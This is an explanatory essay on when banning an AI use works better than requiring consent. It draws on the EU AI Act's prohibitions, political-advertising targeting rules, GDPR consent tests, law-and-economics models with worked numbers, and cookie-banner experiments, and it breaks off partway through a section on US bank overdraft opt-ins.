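# When banning an AI use works better than requiring consent

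## What a ban and a consent requirement each demand

Laws against harmful uses of AI mostly take one of two forms. A *ban* forbids a class of use even if the people affected agree to it. A *consent requirement* allows the use only if a named person has agreed. Governments have long applied both to medicines, consumer credit, pesticides and hazardous waste, and they now apply both to AI. A ban protects people who would have agreed without reading the request or who could not safely have refused, but it also takes the use away from people who understood it, wanted it and would have come to no harm. Which effect is larger depends on the use, who asks for consent and how easily people can evade the rule.

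Two European rules show the difference. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, forbids building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, even if some of the people pictured would consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) requires each person's explicit consent before a platform's automated systems use their personal data to decide whether to show them a campaign's online advertisement.

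The AI Act divides its duties between the *provider*, the firm that supplies an AI system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls them developers and users. Those terms are close enough for most purposes, but someone who uses a system only for personal purposes is not a deployer.

### What counts as consent

EU data protection law has the most developed tests. In Article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, the European Union (2016) defines consent as an indication of a person's wishes that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A lawyer's guide, Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)*, explains what some of these words demand in practice:

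- *Freely given*: the person can refuse without suffering an undue disadvantage. If agreeing is the only way to use a service, the choice is not genuine.
- *Specific*: the agreement covers a stated purpose. A yes to personalised shopping advertisements is no yes to political ones.
- *Informed*: the person knows what they are agreeing to, in language they can follow. Incomplete or misleading information makes the consent invalid.
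- *Unambiguous*: the person does something to show agreement, such as ticking a box. Silence and boxes ticked in advance do not count.

The last test amounts to an *opt-in*, where the default is no unless the person acts to change it. The GDPR adds a right to withdraw consent, so valid consent must be informed, specific, freely given and revocable. In political advertising, the European Union expects withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, and refusing to take no more time or effort than accepting.

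Consent requests can formally meet these tests and still fail in practice. *Manipulative design*, also called a dark pattern, is an interface built to push people towards the answer the asker wants. The recitals to the political advertising rules give as examples asking again after a refusal, hiding the way to withdraw, and setting defaults that are very hard to change. *Consent fatigue* means that people pay less attention to consent requests as the number of requests grows, and it can happen without any bad intent.

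### Who gets asked

In the simplest case, the person who must consent is the user of a service, who decides about their own data or exposure. For an AI-made image, it is the person depicted, who may never have used the software. For face recognition, it is the person scanned, who may not know the camera is there.

When an online service relies on consent to process a child's data, Article 8 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires a parent to give or authorise that consent if the child is under 16, though member states may lower the age to 13. This means one person agrees and another bears the consequences. In treaties on waste and chemicals, *prior informed consent* means that the government of the importing state agrees before a shipment leaves.

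Employees can consent for themselves, but a manager's request is hard to refuse. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, addresses such imbalances of power in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). According to the Czech site danovky.cz, the Board does not recommend consent as a basis for handling staff data, because employers can hardly prove that workers agreed without fear of repercussions. Recital 43 of the UK GDPR, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 43 UK GDPR*, also rules out consent as a legal ground where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly where one of them is a public authority.

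All of this concerns the person whose consent the law requires. *Third-party harm* falls on someone else, and the request for consent leaves out that person's interests, however carefully it is made.

### Kinds of ban

A ban by *purpose* forbids using a tool for a particular aim, but not the tool itself. The AI Act, for example, bans using AI to predict from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime, though the same statistical methods stay legal for other work. A ban by *capability* covers a system because of what it can do, regardless of its maker's intent. Applied strictly, such a ban would cover most general-purpose AI. So among systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people, the EU's rule on "nudification" tools covers only those without adequate safeguards.

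Other bans target a *design feature*. European law prohibits any AI product from using subliminal techniques that cause significant harm, but the provider may keep selling the product once it removes them. Some bans apply to a *type of user*. San Francisco adopted the first American city ban on face recognition in 2019, and Berkeley, Cambridge and Boston followed. According to the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024), these bans bind city officials and departments, so a private shop can run software that the city's police cannot. A law that keeps minors off a service is also a ban by type of user.

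A *moratorium* is a temporary ban. ARTICLE 19 describes it as a way to allow time to debate a technology's effects and find out whether safeguards can deal with them. Some of the American cities have also reversed bans that had no end date.

A *conditional ban* falls between a ban and a consent requirement. It prohibits a use except in listed cases, which someone other than the user must approve or verify. The EU's limits on live face recognition by police have this form, with a court or independent authority approving each listed exception. As with a consent requirement, somebody can say yes, but the approver is an outsider who has no stake in the use and can weigh harm to people whom nobody would otherwise have asked. Much depends on how the exceptions are drafted. ARTICLE 19 warns that exemptions for criminal investigations can allow a technology back into settings where mistakes lead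 to arrest and detention. In its view, how far that happens depends on who decides that an exemption applies, how much discretion they have and what safeguards follow.

### The practices that Article 5 of the AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is the most prominent list of AI bans in force. It began with eight practices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added two more in July 2026 and postponed many of the Act's other duties. The law firm Cooley gives the dates of application and notes that the new prohibitions do not exempt systems already on the market. The table paraphrases the Act, whose official text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

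| Point | Forbidden practice | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| (b) | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic hardship to the same effect | 2 February 2025 |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | 2 February 2025 |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone | 2 February 2025 |
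| (e) | Building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping | 2 February 2025 |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| (g) | Sorting people by biometric data to deduce race, beliefs, union membership or sexual orientation | 2 February 2025 |
| (h) | Live remote biometric identification in public places for policing, with listed exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
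| (ba) | Realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent | 2 December 2026 |
| (bb) | Child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |

The heading "prohibited practices" covers different types of rules. Point (h) is a conditional ban. By the definitions above, point (ba) is a consent requirement, because the image is lawful if the person depicted agrees to it. No one's agreement can make child sexual abuse material lawful, although the European Union allows for activities that national law authorises, such as criminal investigations and safety testing.

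### When a consent requirement works as a ban

A consent requirement can stop a use completely in two situations. The first is when valid consent is impossible to get. A camera in a station concourse scans thousands of strangers, and no operator could obtain specific, informed consent from each of them. The second is when people can agree, but hardly freely, as in the workplace. Under the same statute, a regulator who takes "freely given" seriously will reject nearly every such agreement, effectively banning the practice, while one who accepts signed forms will allow nearly everything.

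In the other situation, consent is possible but more trouble to collect than the use is worth. The EU's political advertising rules are the usual example. Article 18 applies both a ban and a consent requirement to the use of personal data to target or deliver political advertisements online. The European Union permits this use only with data that the advertiser or platform collected directly from the person, and only with explicit consent given separately for political advertising. It bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or religion, even with consent. It also bans targeting anyone known to be at least a year below voting age. If someone refuses by an automated signal, a platform may not ask again unless circumstances have changed substantially. People who refuse must get an equivalent service without political advertising.

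Article 18 does not ban political advertising itself, but Google and Meta had both left the market by the time the rules applied in full, on 10 October 2025 according to the European Commission. Two months earlier, Euronews (2025) had published the argument that the separate-consent rule would effectively end personalised political advertising. The consent requirement may have driven the platforms out, but this sequence of events does not prove it.

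The firms gave other reasons. Kroeber-Riel (2024), Google's vice president for government affairs in Europe, complained in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* that the law defined political advertising too broadly to identify at scale, that there was no reliable data on local elections in 27 countries, and that technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline, but did not mention consent. Google had also stopped political advertising in France, Canada and Brazil when it could not immediately meet their requirements, so its departure from the EU may have had little to do with the consent requirement.

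Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) comes closer. Meta objected to "extensive restrictions on ad targeting and delivery" and to having no guarantee that a redesigned product would count as compliant. When the advertisements stopped on 6 October, *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics* (Sours, 2025) again cited complexity and legal uncertainty. Meta did not name consent either, though the consent rule is one of the targeting restrictions it complained about. Who Targets Me's *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* also interprets Meta's exit as a response to the targeting provisions. Open Terms Archive's *Political Advertising After the TTPA* offers a technical explanation: the platforms had not designed their advertising systems to produce a verifiable record of where data came from, who had consented and how each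 advertisement reached its audience.

The consent requirement was probably one of several burdens on the firms, and the public record does not show how large it was. Article 18 does not require consent for an advertisement shown to everybody without using personal data, so a firm that objected only to the consent rule could have kept selling untargeted space. The case does show that lawmakers set conditions, including consent, for a practice they meant to keep legal, and that the two firms treated those conditions as a reason to stop.

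### Four yardsticks for "better"

Whether a ban works better than a consent requirement depends on how success is measured. Four measures cover most of the relevant outcomes, and political advertising after October 2025 gives an early indication of each.

*Harm prevented* includes harm to the person asked for consent and to third parties. How much harm a consent requirement prevents depends on its *screening rate*, the share of harmful uses it stops. How much a ban prevents depends on the *surviving share*, the part of the use that continues despite the ban. Neither figure exists for political advertising. Monitoring groups have counted advertisements and money, but nobody has shown whether voters now face less manipulation.

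*Good uses lost* are the harmless or helpful uses that disappear along with the harmful ones. Some groups can lose more than others. According to Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation*, German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of political spending on the major platforms, and the Greens for roughly ten times as much. By the time of a later state election in Saxony-Anhalt, official party spending had fallen to effectively zero. The group infers that this helped the AfD, which depends less on paid ads. The spending figures support the claim that the AfD's rivals lost more of a tool they used, but not that this changed votes.

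*Burden of enforcement* is the money and time that authorities, firms and the people asked for consent spend. A consent requirement obliges somebody to keep proof of each agreement, while a ban obliges somebody to find the forbidden use. Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) reports that Hungary held its April 2026 parliamentary election without a working authority to enforce the advertising rules. That left the search for forbidden ads largely to the platforms.

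*Evasion* means continuing a banned practice, sometimes in disguise. It overlaps with *substitution*, which means switching to another product or practice that may be safer or worse. Liberties found both in Hungary. One pro-government network launched 183 political advertisements on Meta's services after the company stopped accepting them, at an estimated cost of at least €200,000. Meta eventually classified 84% of them as political, many only after they had reached a large audience. Other money went to proxy pages and influencers, where outsiders could trace it less easily than spending on the labelled advertisements it replaced. These advertisers were evading a company policy that carried no legal penalty, so the Hungarian figures are a poor guide to how well a statutory ban with fines would work.

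## A model of the choice, with numbers

### Property, liability and inalienability

When the law gives someone a right, it must also decide whether that person can give it up. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguished three forms of protection:

- Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the right must buy it from its holder, at a price the holder accepts. The holder can always refuse.
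- Under a *liability rule*, others may take or destroy the right without asking, as long as they pay a value that a court or other public body sets.
- Under an *inalienability rule*, the holder may not transfer the right even to a willing buyer.

A consent requirement is a property rule, and a ban is an inalienability rule. The two can overlap because Calabresi and Melamed also count preconditions for a valid sale as a kind of inalienability. The GDPR's tests for valid consent are such preconditions.

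They give several reasons for making a right inalienable, including harm to third parties. For example, if a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbours lose. In theory they could pay the owner not to sell, but when there are many of them, each waits for the others to pay. The state could instead tax the sale by the amount of the harm. But if the harm is so large that no buyer would ever pay the tax, prohibiting the sale saves the effort of working out the amount.

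Some harms to others, which Calabresi and Melamed call "moralisms", have no acceptable price, such as the distress people feel when someone sells a kidney or sells himself into slavery. People may also want to prevent themselves from giving in to a temptation they expect to regret, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Or other people may judge that someone cannot choose well, which is the usual reason for restrictions on minors. Calabresi and Melamed accept that this last reason for a ban conflicts with the usual economic premise that people know best what is good for them. They also warn that every prohibition makes some people richer and others poorer, and that this may be its real purpose.

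A comparison of bans and consent leaves out a third option, liability. It suits cases where asking first is impractical. For example, a driver cannot negotiate in advance with everyone he might hit. Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Neither Consent nor Property*, simulated a Chinese market in which hospitals sell data to AI firms. Welfare was highest when the buyer was liable for harm resulting from the data's use, and lower under informed consent. They estimated the traders' preferences by putting choice questions to language models instead of people, so the result is a reason to consider liability rather than a measurement of its benefits.

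### When an enforcer can see the use but not the breach

Economists generally prefer taxing a harmful activity to prohibiting it, because people who value the activity highly can pay and carry on. *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) argues that governments often prohibit or cap activities anyway because violations then cost less to find. If a city taxes Sunday liquor sales, shops can record them as Saturday sales, and an inspector has to go through the books. If the city bans Sunday sales, the inspector only has to drive past, and any passer-by can report an open shop.

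Their model has an enforcer, who may be an official, a competitor or an annoyed neighbour. The enforcer gains A from each conviction and pays c to prove a violation in court. Violations of the ban cost nothing to find. Under the finer rule, here a tax, the enforcer must also pay K to find out whether a firm has broken it. That leaves three possibilities:

- If A is greater than K + c, enforcing the tax is worthwhile, and the tax does better than the ban.
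- If A lies between c and K + c, enforcers will act on a ban but not on a tax.
- If A is less than c, they will enforce neither.

Suppose 30% of firms gain 10 from the activity, the rest gain 1, and each firm that operates causes 5 in harm to society. Average welfare per firm is then as follows.

| Situation | Who operates | Welfare per firm |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | Everyone | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 − 5 = −1.3 |
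| Enforced ban | No one | 0 |
| Enforced tax of 5 | The 30% who gain 10 | 0.3 × (10 − 5) = 1.5 |

Now let A = 4 and c = 1. If K = 2, finding and proving a violation of the tax costs 3, which is less than the enforcer gains, so the tax works and welfare is 1.5. If K = 5, the cost is 6 and nobody investigates. Welfare would then be −1.3 under a tax and 0 under the ban, which is the best rule available. The activity's harm and value are the same in both cases, so the ban becomes the best rule only because detection costs more.

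Some firms cheat even when the tax works. If all firms paid, enforcers would have no reason to investigate, and without investigations all firms would cheat. In equilibrium, an enforcer just breaks even on an investigation, so the share of firms that cheat, times A − c, equals K. That share is therefore K/(A − c), or two-thirds when K = 2. The working paper calls this the share that pays, but that must be a mistake, since compliance would then rise as cheating became harder to detect.

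Welfare is still 1.5 when two-thirds of the remaining firms cheat. Suppose the fine is 20. Enforcers then check a quarter of firms, so cheating costs a firm 5 on average, the same as the tax. A firm that gains only 1 therefore leaves the market rather than pay the tax or cheat. The model treats the costs of investigation and proof as transfers, so it leaves them out of welfare. With one potential enforcer for each operating firm, counting these costs would lower welfare from 1.5 to 1.3.

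For a ban to beat no enforcement, the activity must also do more harm than good overall. With these numbers, it does so only when fewer than about 44% of firms are the kind that gain 10. If half were, no enforcement would yield 0.5 per firm, and a ban would be worse.

An alternative is to pay enforcers more, raising A until they find it worthwhile to enforce the tax. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that larger rewards also encourage enforcers to bring bad cases and lead to more false convictions.

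### From taxes to consent

Under a consent requirement, as under the tax, an enforcer cannot tell whether a use is lawful just by seeing it. An inspector who finds emotion-recognition software running in an office still has to learn what the workers knew, whether they could refuse, and what would have happened if they had. K is the cost of finding out whether their consent was valid. Under a ban without exceptions, finding the software is enough to establish a violation.

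The comparison is loose in other ways. A tax equal to the harm drives out the firms whose gains are smaller than the harm they do. A consent requirement allows the uses people agree to, and people sometimes accept harmful uses and refuse harmless ones. Even a perfectly enforced consent requirement might therefore fall short of 1.5. The model also assumes that finding violations of a ban costs nothing, which is plausible for an open liquor shop but less so for software running on a distant server. If the use is hidden, a ban has a detection cost too.

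Another difference is that taxpayers do not set their own tax, while the firm that asks for consent usually decides what happens to people who refuse. *Consumer Consent Regulation* (Strausz, 2025) shows how much this can matter, using a model in which a monopolist sells a product that buyers value at anything from 0 to 1. Personal data would reveal exactly how much each buyer values it.

Suppose the valuations are spread evenly. Without data, the firm does best by charging 0.5. Half the buyers purchase, the firm earns 0.25 per potential buyer, and buyers gain 0.125 on average. With data, the firm can charge each buyer exactly what the product is worth to them, which leaves buyers with nothing. A right to refuse doesn't solve this, because the firm can announce that anyone who refuses will pay 10. Everyone then consents, though no one is careless, tired or deceived, and buyers again gain nothing.

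The remedy is to regulate the offer made to people who refuse. If the law caps their price at 0.5, buyers who value the product at more than that refuse and pay 0.5, while the rest consent and pay what the product is worth to them. This version of consent does better than a ban on data collection, because buyers are as well off as they would be under the ban and the firm's profit rises to 0.375.

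However, the regulator has to know roughly where to set the cap. Strausz shows that requiring only a "reasonable" offer would fail if "reasonable" means a price that makes business sense once someone has refused. The firm would infer that the people who refuse value the product most, and charge them more. He acknowledges that competition and reputation limit such tactics in real markets. The EU's political advertising rules address the same problem by requiring an equivalent service for people who refuse.

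### A break-even test

A simple calculation can combine these considerations. In a given class of AI uses, a share s is harmful. Each harmful use does harm h, and each benign use has value v. A consent requirement stops a share q of the harmful uses (the screening rate) and, through refusals and paperwork, a share f of the benign ones. Under a ban, a share e_h of the harmful uses and a share e_b of the benign uses continue.

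Per original use, a consent requirement leaves s·h·(1 − q) of harm and (1 − s)·v·(1 − f) of benefit. A ban leaves s·h·e_h of harm and (1 − s)·v·e_b of benefit. The ban does better when

**s·h·[(1 − q) − e_h] > (1 − s)·v·[(1 − f) − e_b]**

The left side is the extra harm that the ban prevents, and the right side is the extra benefit that it destroys.

Suppose a fifth of uses are harmful (s = 0.2), with h = 20 and v = 3, and consent stops 10% of benign uses (f = 0.1). A fifth of harmful uses continue under the ban (e_h = 0.2), but only 5% of benign ones do (e_b = 0.05), assuming people with harmless aims are more likely to obey. The right side is then 2.04. If q = 0.1, the left side is 2.8 and the ban is better. If q = 0.3, the left side is 2.0 and consent is slightly better. If q = 0.6, the left side is 0.8 and consent is clearly better. The two sides are equal when the screening rate q is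 0.29.

| Rule | Harm left | Benefit left | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.00 | 2.40 | −1.60 |
| Consent, q = 0.1 | 3.60 | 2.16 | −1.44 |
| Consent, q = 0.3 | 2.80 | 2.16 | −0.64 |
| Consent, q = 0.6 | 1.60 | 2.16 | +0.56 |
| Ban, e_h = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.12 | −0.68 |
| Ban, e_h = 0.6 | 2.40 | 0.12 | −2.28 |

In the last row, 60% of harmful uses evade the ban. The left side of the test then falls to 1.2 even with q at 0.1, so requiring consent works better. The ban is also worse than having no rule, because it removes nearly all the good uses and fewer than half of the bad ones. With q at 0.1, the ban stops being the better choice once more than 39% of harmful uses evade it.

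More serious harm strengthens the case for a ban only if the ban stops more of the harmful uses than the consent requirement does. If h doubles to 40, the break-even screening rate rises from 0.29 to about 0.55, but it can never exceed 1 − e_h, here 0.8, however large h becomes. Above a screening rate of 1 − e_h, the consent requirement stops more of the harmful uses than the ban does, so greater harm favours consent. Serious harm alone is therefore not enough to justify a ban that people can easily evade.

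The formula leaves out the cost of enforcement. The difference in cost per use belongs on the right side if the ban costs more to enforce, and on the left if the consent requirement does. With q at 0.1, the ban is ahead by 0.76, so it would lose its lead if it cost over 0.76 more per use to enforce than the consent requirement. Substitution changes v and e_h. If people who lose a benign use can switch to something almost as good, v is only the small difference in value between the two. If harmful users move to another harmful product, that harm counts towards e_h.

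Of these quantities, q is probably the easiest to misjudge, because a high refusal rate does not necessarily mean good screening. In the field experiment *Designing Consent*, users accepted all cookies more than half the time even without manipulative design. That figure does not show whether the people who refused were the ones who would have been harmed. If people refuse at random, q equals f, and the consent requirement only shrinks the whole practice.

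### Harm to people nobody asked

Even careful, well-informed consent can have a screening rate of zero when most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose a use does 20 units of harm, of which 4 fall on the person asked, who also gains 5 from the use. That person has good reason to consent, but h in the test is still the full 20.

Information about one person often helps to predict others. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys data from people who resemble one another. It measures how much the platform learns about a person by how much the error in the platform's predictions falls.

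The model has a platform and two people, Ana and Ben. Removing all uncertainty about either person counts as one unit of information, which is worth 1 to the platform. Ana values a unit of her privacy at 0.5, and Ben values a unit of his at 3. Ana's data remove half the uncertainty about her and, because she and Ben are similar (a correlation of about 0.89), 40% of the uncertainty about him.

Ana loses 0.25 of privacy by selling her data and will accept 0.25 for it. The platform learns 0.9 in total and pays 0.25, so it gains 0.65. Ben loses 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, although he sold nothing and agreed to nothing. The platform does not buy Ben's own data because it would cost more than it is worth to the platform. The sale changes total welfare by 0.65 − 1.2 = −0.55, so forbidding it would have raised total welfare even though both parties were willing.

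Users can also all agree to sell their data and all end up worse off. Suppose Ana and Ben each value a unit of privacy at 2. If both sell, the platform learns 0.625 about each of them, so each loses 1.25 in privacy. But once Ben has sold, the platform already knows 0.4 about Ana, and her own data add only 0.225. She will therefore accept 0.45 for them, and Ben will accept the same for the same reason. Each ends up 0.80 worse off and the platform gains 0.35, for a combined loss of 1.25.

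This second result relies on an extra assumption by Acemoglu and colleagues, that the platform can steer people to the outcome it prefers. At those prices it would also be stable for neither person to sell, because the first to sell would lose privacy worth 1 for a payment of 0.45. The first example does not need the assumption, because Ana would sell whatever Ben did.

Acemoglu and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for closing the market to raise welfare. Some people value their privacy less than the platform values their data, so they will always sell. Closing the market helps if the net harm their sales do to people who value privacy highly exceeds the largest possible gain from information about the sellers. For Ana and Ben in the first example, the harm is 0.8 and the possible gain is about 0.31. If the people who value privacy highly do not resemble anyone else in the relevant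 ways, the market works well and there is no case for closing it on these grounds.

When someone lets an AI agent act for them, its actions can likewise affect people who did not agree to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the authority to act as "a right with a third-party externality".

One response is to ask the third parties for consent as well. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun 2026) models a retailer that passes information about one customer to a second seller, such as an insurer, which then changes the prices it offers to similar people. In the paper's numerical example, those who pay more as a result lose about 0.16, and those who get a discount gain about 0.50. With no rule, the combined gain is about 0.35. A ban on using the data to set other people's prices reduces it to zero. If each affected person can veto the use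 of the data in setting their own price, only those who would gain agree, and the combined gain is about 0.50.

Consent therefore works better than either a ban or no rule in this case, but the conditions are demanding. The seller must be able to exclude one person without excluding everyone, the law must make the seller honor each veto, and people must know whether they stand to gain or lose. Excluding one person is possible with separate prices, but hard with a camera that scans a crowd or a face-recognition database whose builder does not know whom to ask.

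### The case for finer instruments

Economists have traditionally objected that bans waste information. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell 2002) points out that a firm usually knows better than the state what it would cost to reduce a harmful activity. A tax equal to the harm uses that knowledge, because the firm continues only as long as its gain exceeds the damage. A limit on quantity is in effect an extreme tax, zero up to the limit and prohibitive above it. A ban sets the limit at zero, and there is seldom reason to think that a prohibitive tax on any amount of the activity matches the actual harm.

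They argue that uncertainty about the harm does not justify choosing a ban over a tax. Suppose the social cost in the earlier example is equally likely to be 2 or 8. The expected cost is still 5, and under a tax of 5, firms that gain 10 still continue and those that gain 1 still stop. The state will sometimes set the tax too high or too low, but a fixed limit relies on no better information about harm and uses less information about benefits. The argument assumes that the size of the harm is unrelated to how much it costs firms to control it.

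The equivalent argument for consent is that individuals know things about their own lives that a legislature cannot. This argument is strong when the person asked understands the use, can refuse and bears most of the consequences, but it is weak for Ana and Ben because Ana can't tell from what she knows about herself how much Ben values his privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a separate tax on each person's data could correct the problem but would be impractical. They propose instead that an intermediary remove the part of each person's data that reveals information about others. Where that is feasible, it would preserve more good uses than closing the market.

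Kaplow and Shavell say in their conclusion that they have not considered administrative costs, and those costs produce Glaeser and Shleifer's result. The two positions are therefore compatible. The finer rule is better if someone will enforce it, but otherwise the ban can be better.

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, object more directly that Glaeser and Shleifer mostly ignore how enforcement reduces quantities in practice, which is by punishing suppliers. Punishment raises suppliers' costs and prices, and if buyers are not very sensitive to price, total spending on the illegal good goes up. Their central estimate is that a 10% rise in the price of illegal drugs cuts consumption by about 5%. They calculate that, at that rate, a war on drugs can be worthwhile only if the harm to society is more than twice the value to users.

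They also note that when the United States prohibited alcohol, most legal producers left the business, and others who were better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. A similar shift would raise e_h in the break-even test, so an estimate of evasion based only on how today's lawful suppliers would behave could be much too low.

Becker and colleagues conclude that the best tax always beats the best prohibition, because taxed legal firms can undercut illegal ones. This depends on two conditions: the state can punish untaxed sellers enough to keep their costs above those of legal firms, and demand doesn't fall much merely because the good is illegal. They concede that the evidence on the second condition is unclear. A consent requirement raises no revenue, so only part of their argument applies to it, namely that users have less reason to go to an unlawful supplier when a lawful version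 of the service exists, even one with conditions attached.

A ban also makes it harder to discover a mistake. Kaplow and Shavell note that a regulator who sets a tax can learn about firms' costs from their responses and then adjust the rate, but learns nothing about those costs when firms just obey a limit. A complete ban likewise leaves no lawful users whose choices would show how much they valued the service. If the legislature underestimated v, it may never find out, unless the ban has an end date or exceptions that allow some uses to continue under observation.

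## Why people agree without choosing: repeated requests and interested sellers

A consent requirement screens out harmful uses only if people's answers depend on what the request would allow. But people may skip or misread the notice, and many answer out of habit or take whichever option the screen makes easiest. The firm that designs the request often profits when people agree, so it has little reason to fix these problems.

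### Too many notices to read

Hardly anyone has time to read the privacy policies they agree to. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated that an American internet user would need roughly 200 hours a year to read the policy of every site they visited. The estimate is old, but people now use more services, so it is unlikely to be too high.

Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, and advertisers use some of them to follow people from site to site. EU law requires consent for any cookies that the service does not need, so websites ask for it with banners. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz and Degeling, 2019) reports three experiments that varied the banner's position, wording and choices on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. More people accepted tracking when they had a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each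 category or company separately. If every box started unticked, as a strict opt-in requires, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to everything.

Most people may not answer cookie banners. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a study in which 68% of visitors closed or ignored the banner, 25.4% accepted all cookies, 5.3% rejected them all and 0.4% opened the detailed settings. Among those who either accepted or rejected all cookies, 83% accepted. Another study in the same review found that 24% accept all, 21% reject all and 33% customise their choices. Because these results differ so much, the acceptance rate for one banner is weak evidence of the rate for another.

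*Designing Consent*, a field experiment, comes closer to ordinary browsing. Its American volunteers installed a browser extension that replaced websites' cookie banners with one of six designs, varied at random across people and sites, and carried out their choices where it technically could. Users accepted all cookies more than half the time even without manipulation. Moving an option behind an extra click had much larger effects than other manipulative designs. Many people dismissed the banner without choosing, and a survey found that they were often confused about what would happen if they did.

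The experiment only partly supports the idea of consent fatigue. Early results showed no sign that frequent pop-ups changed which options people chose, but people became more likely over time to close the pop-up without answering. This is arguably fatigue too, and its effect depends entirely on which choice applies by default.

Habit also makes the experiments harder to interpret. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) repeats a warning that many banner studies are small and that their participants have already learned to click "accept" on sites that gave them no real choice. If so, a high acceptance rate may reflect participants' years of experience with earlier banners more than the design of the banner being tested.

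Even people who stop to think about a consent request may have no settled preference about privacy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Acquisti and colleagues (2013) in a shopping mall. Some shoppers received a $10 gift card that left their purchases anonymous, and others received a $12 card that linked purchases to their names. The researchers then offered each group a swap. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, but only 9.7% of those who started with the tracked card switched to the anonymous one. Anonymity cost $2 in both cases, so the difference came from which card they started with. A consent requirement with a default of no may therefore protect many people who would not have paid for that protection.

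### Banners in 2026 and the plan to replace them

Many websites still make refusing cookies harder than accepting them. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) examined 1,058 cookie notices. Of these, 51% had buttons to accept, reject and open settings, and another 16% had only accept and reject buttons. On 22%, visitors could accept at once but had to go through the settings to refuse. The rest mostly gave information without a meaningful choice, had only an accept button, or asked visitors to accept or pay. In total, about a third had no direct way to refuse. The notices used 147 different labels for accepting and 112 for rejecting.

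Consent banners can steer people towards accepting even when they include a reject button. *Senseful Consense* cites a study of the 500 most popular German websites, in which 86% of banners with a reject button used visual cues to do this. In a small survey of people with visual impairments reported in *Invisible, Unreadable, and Inaudible Cookie Notices* (2023), 20% said they agreed to cookies when they wanted to do something else.

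One remedy is to ask people once, in the browser, and have every website follow the answer. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato and colleagues estimate from a statistical model of their experiment's results that this would help consumers far more than better banners, because people would no longer spend time on repeated decisions. If each site has to ask separately, they find that the best banner shows all options clearly and treats silence as acceptance, whereas the GDPR requires people to actively agree. Their calculation measures benefits to the person browsing, so it leaves out harm to third parties, which might justify a stricter default.

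The European Commission proposed browser signals in the data-protection part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that also amended the AI Act. Websites would have had to obey the signals, and large browser makers would have had to offer them after four years. According to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026), the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed the provision on 18 June 2026. The German news site netzpolitik.org attributed the removal to intensive lobbying in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026). In September, 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics used an *Open Letter*, published by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, to ask for the signals back.

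They did not persuade the Council, which left the signals out of the position it adopted on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Under that position, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), websites would have to let people refuse with one click, and after a refusal they could not ask again for the same purpose for four months. Several low-risk uses, such as a site's own anonymous visitor statistics, would need no consent.

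This would reduce the number of banners and remove the extra click that *Designing Consent* found so effective. But someone who regularly visits 50 sites and always refuses could still get 150 requests a year. None of it is law yet. Cornelißen expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the institutions must negotiate. The Council also wants to give member states another 24 months to put the cookie rules into national law.

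### How American banks sold an opt-in

Cookie studies measure clicks well but harm poorly, because nobody knows how much a given cookie harmed the person who accepted it. Bank overdrafts have a price in dollars, and they also show what happens when the law makes refusal the default but lets the seller ask for consent.

An overdraft occurs when a customer spends more than the account holds and the bank covers the difference. Before 2010, most American banks did this at their own discretion and charged a fee. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) cites a government study of banks in 2006, in which the median debit-card overdraft that led to a fee was about $20 and the median fee was $27. If the customer repaid the overdraft within a week, the fee amounted to an annual interest rate of more than 7,000%. Many banks also offered cheaper cover, typically a credit line at 18% a year or a $5 transfer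 from a linked account.

Three-quarters of account holders never overdrew. The 14% who overdrew at least five times a year paid more than 90% of all overdraft fees, and they were disproportionately poor or from minorities.

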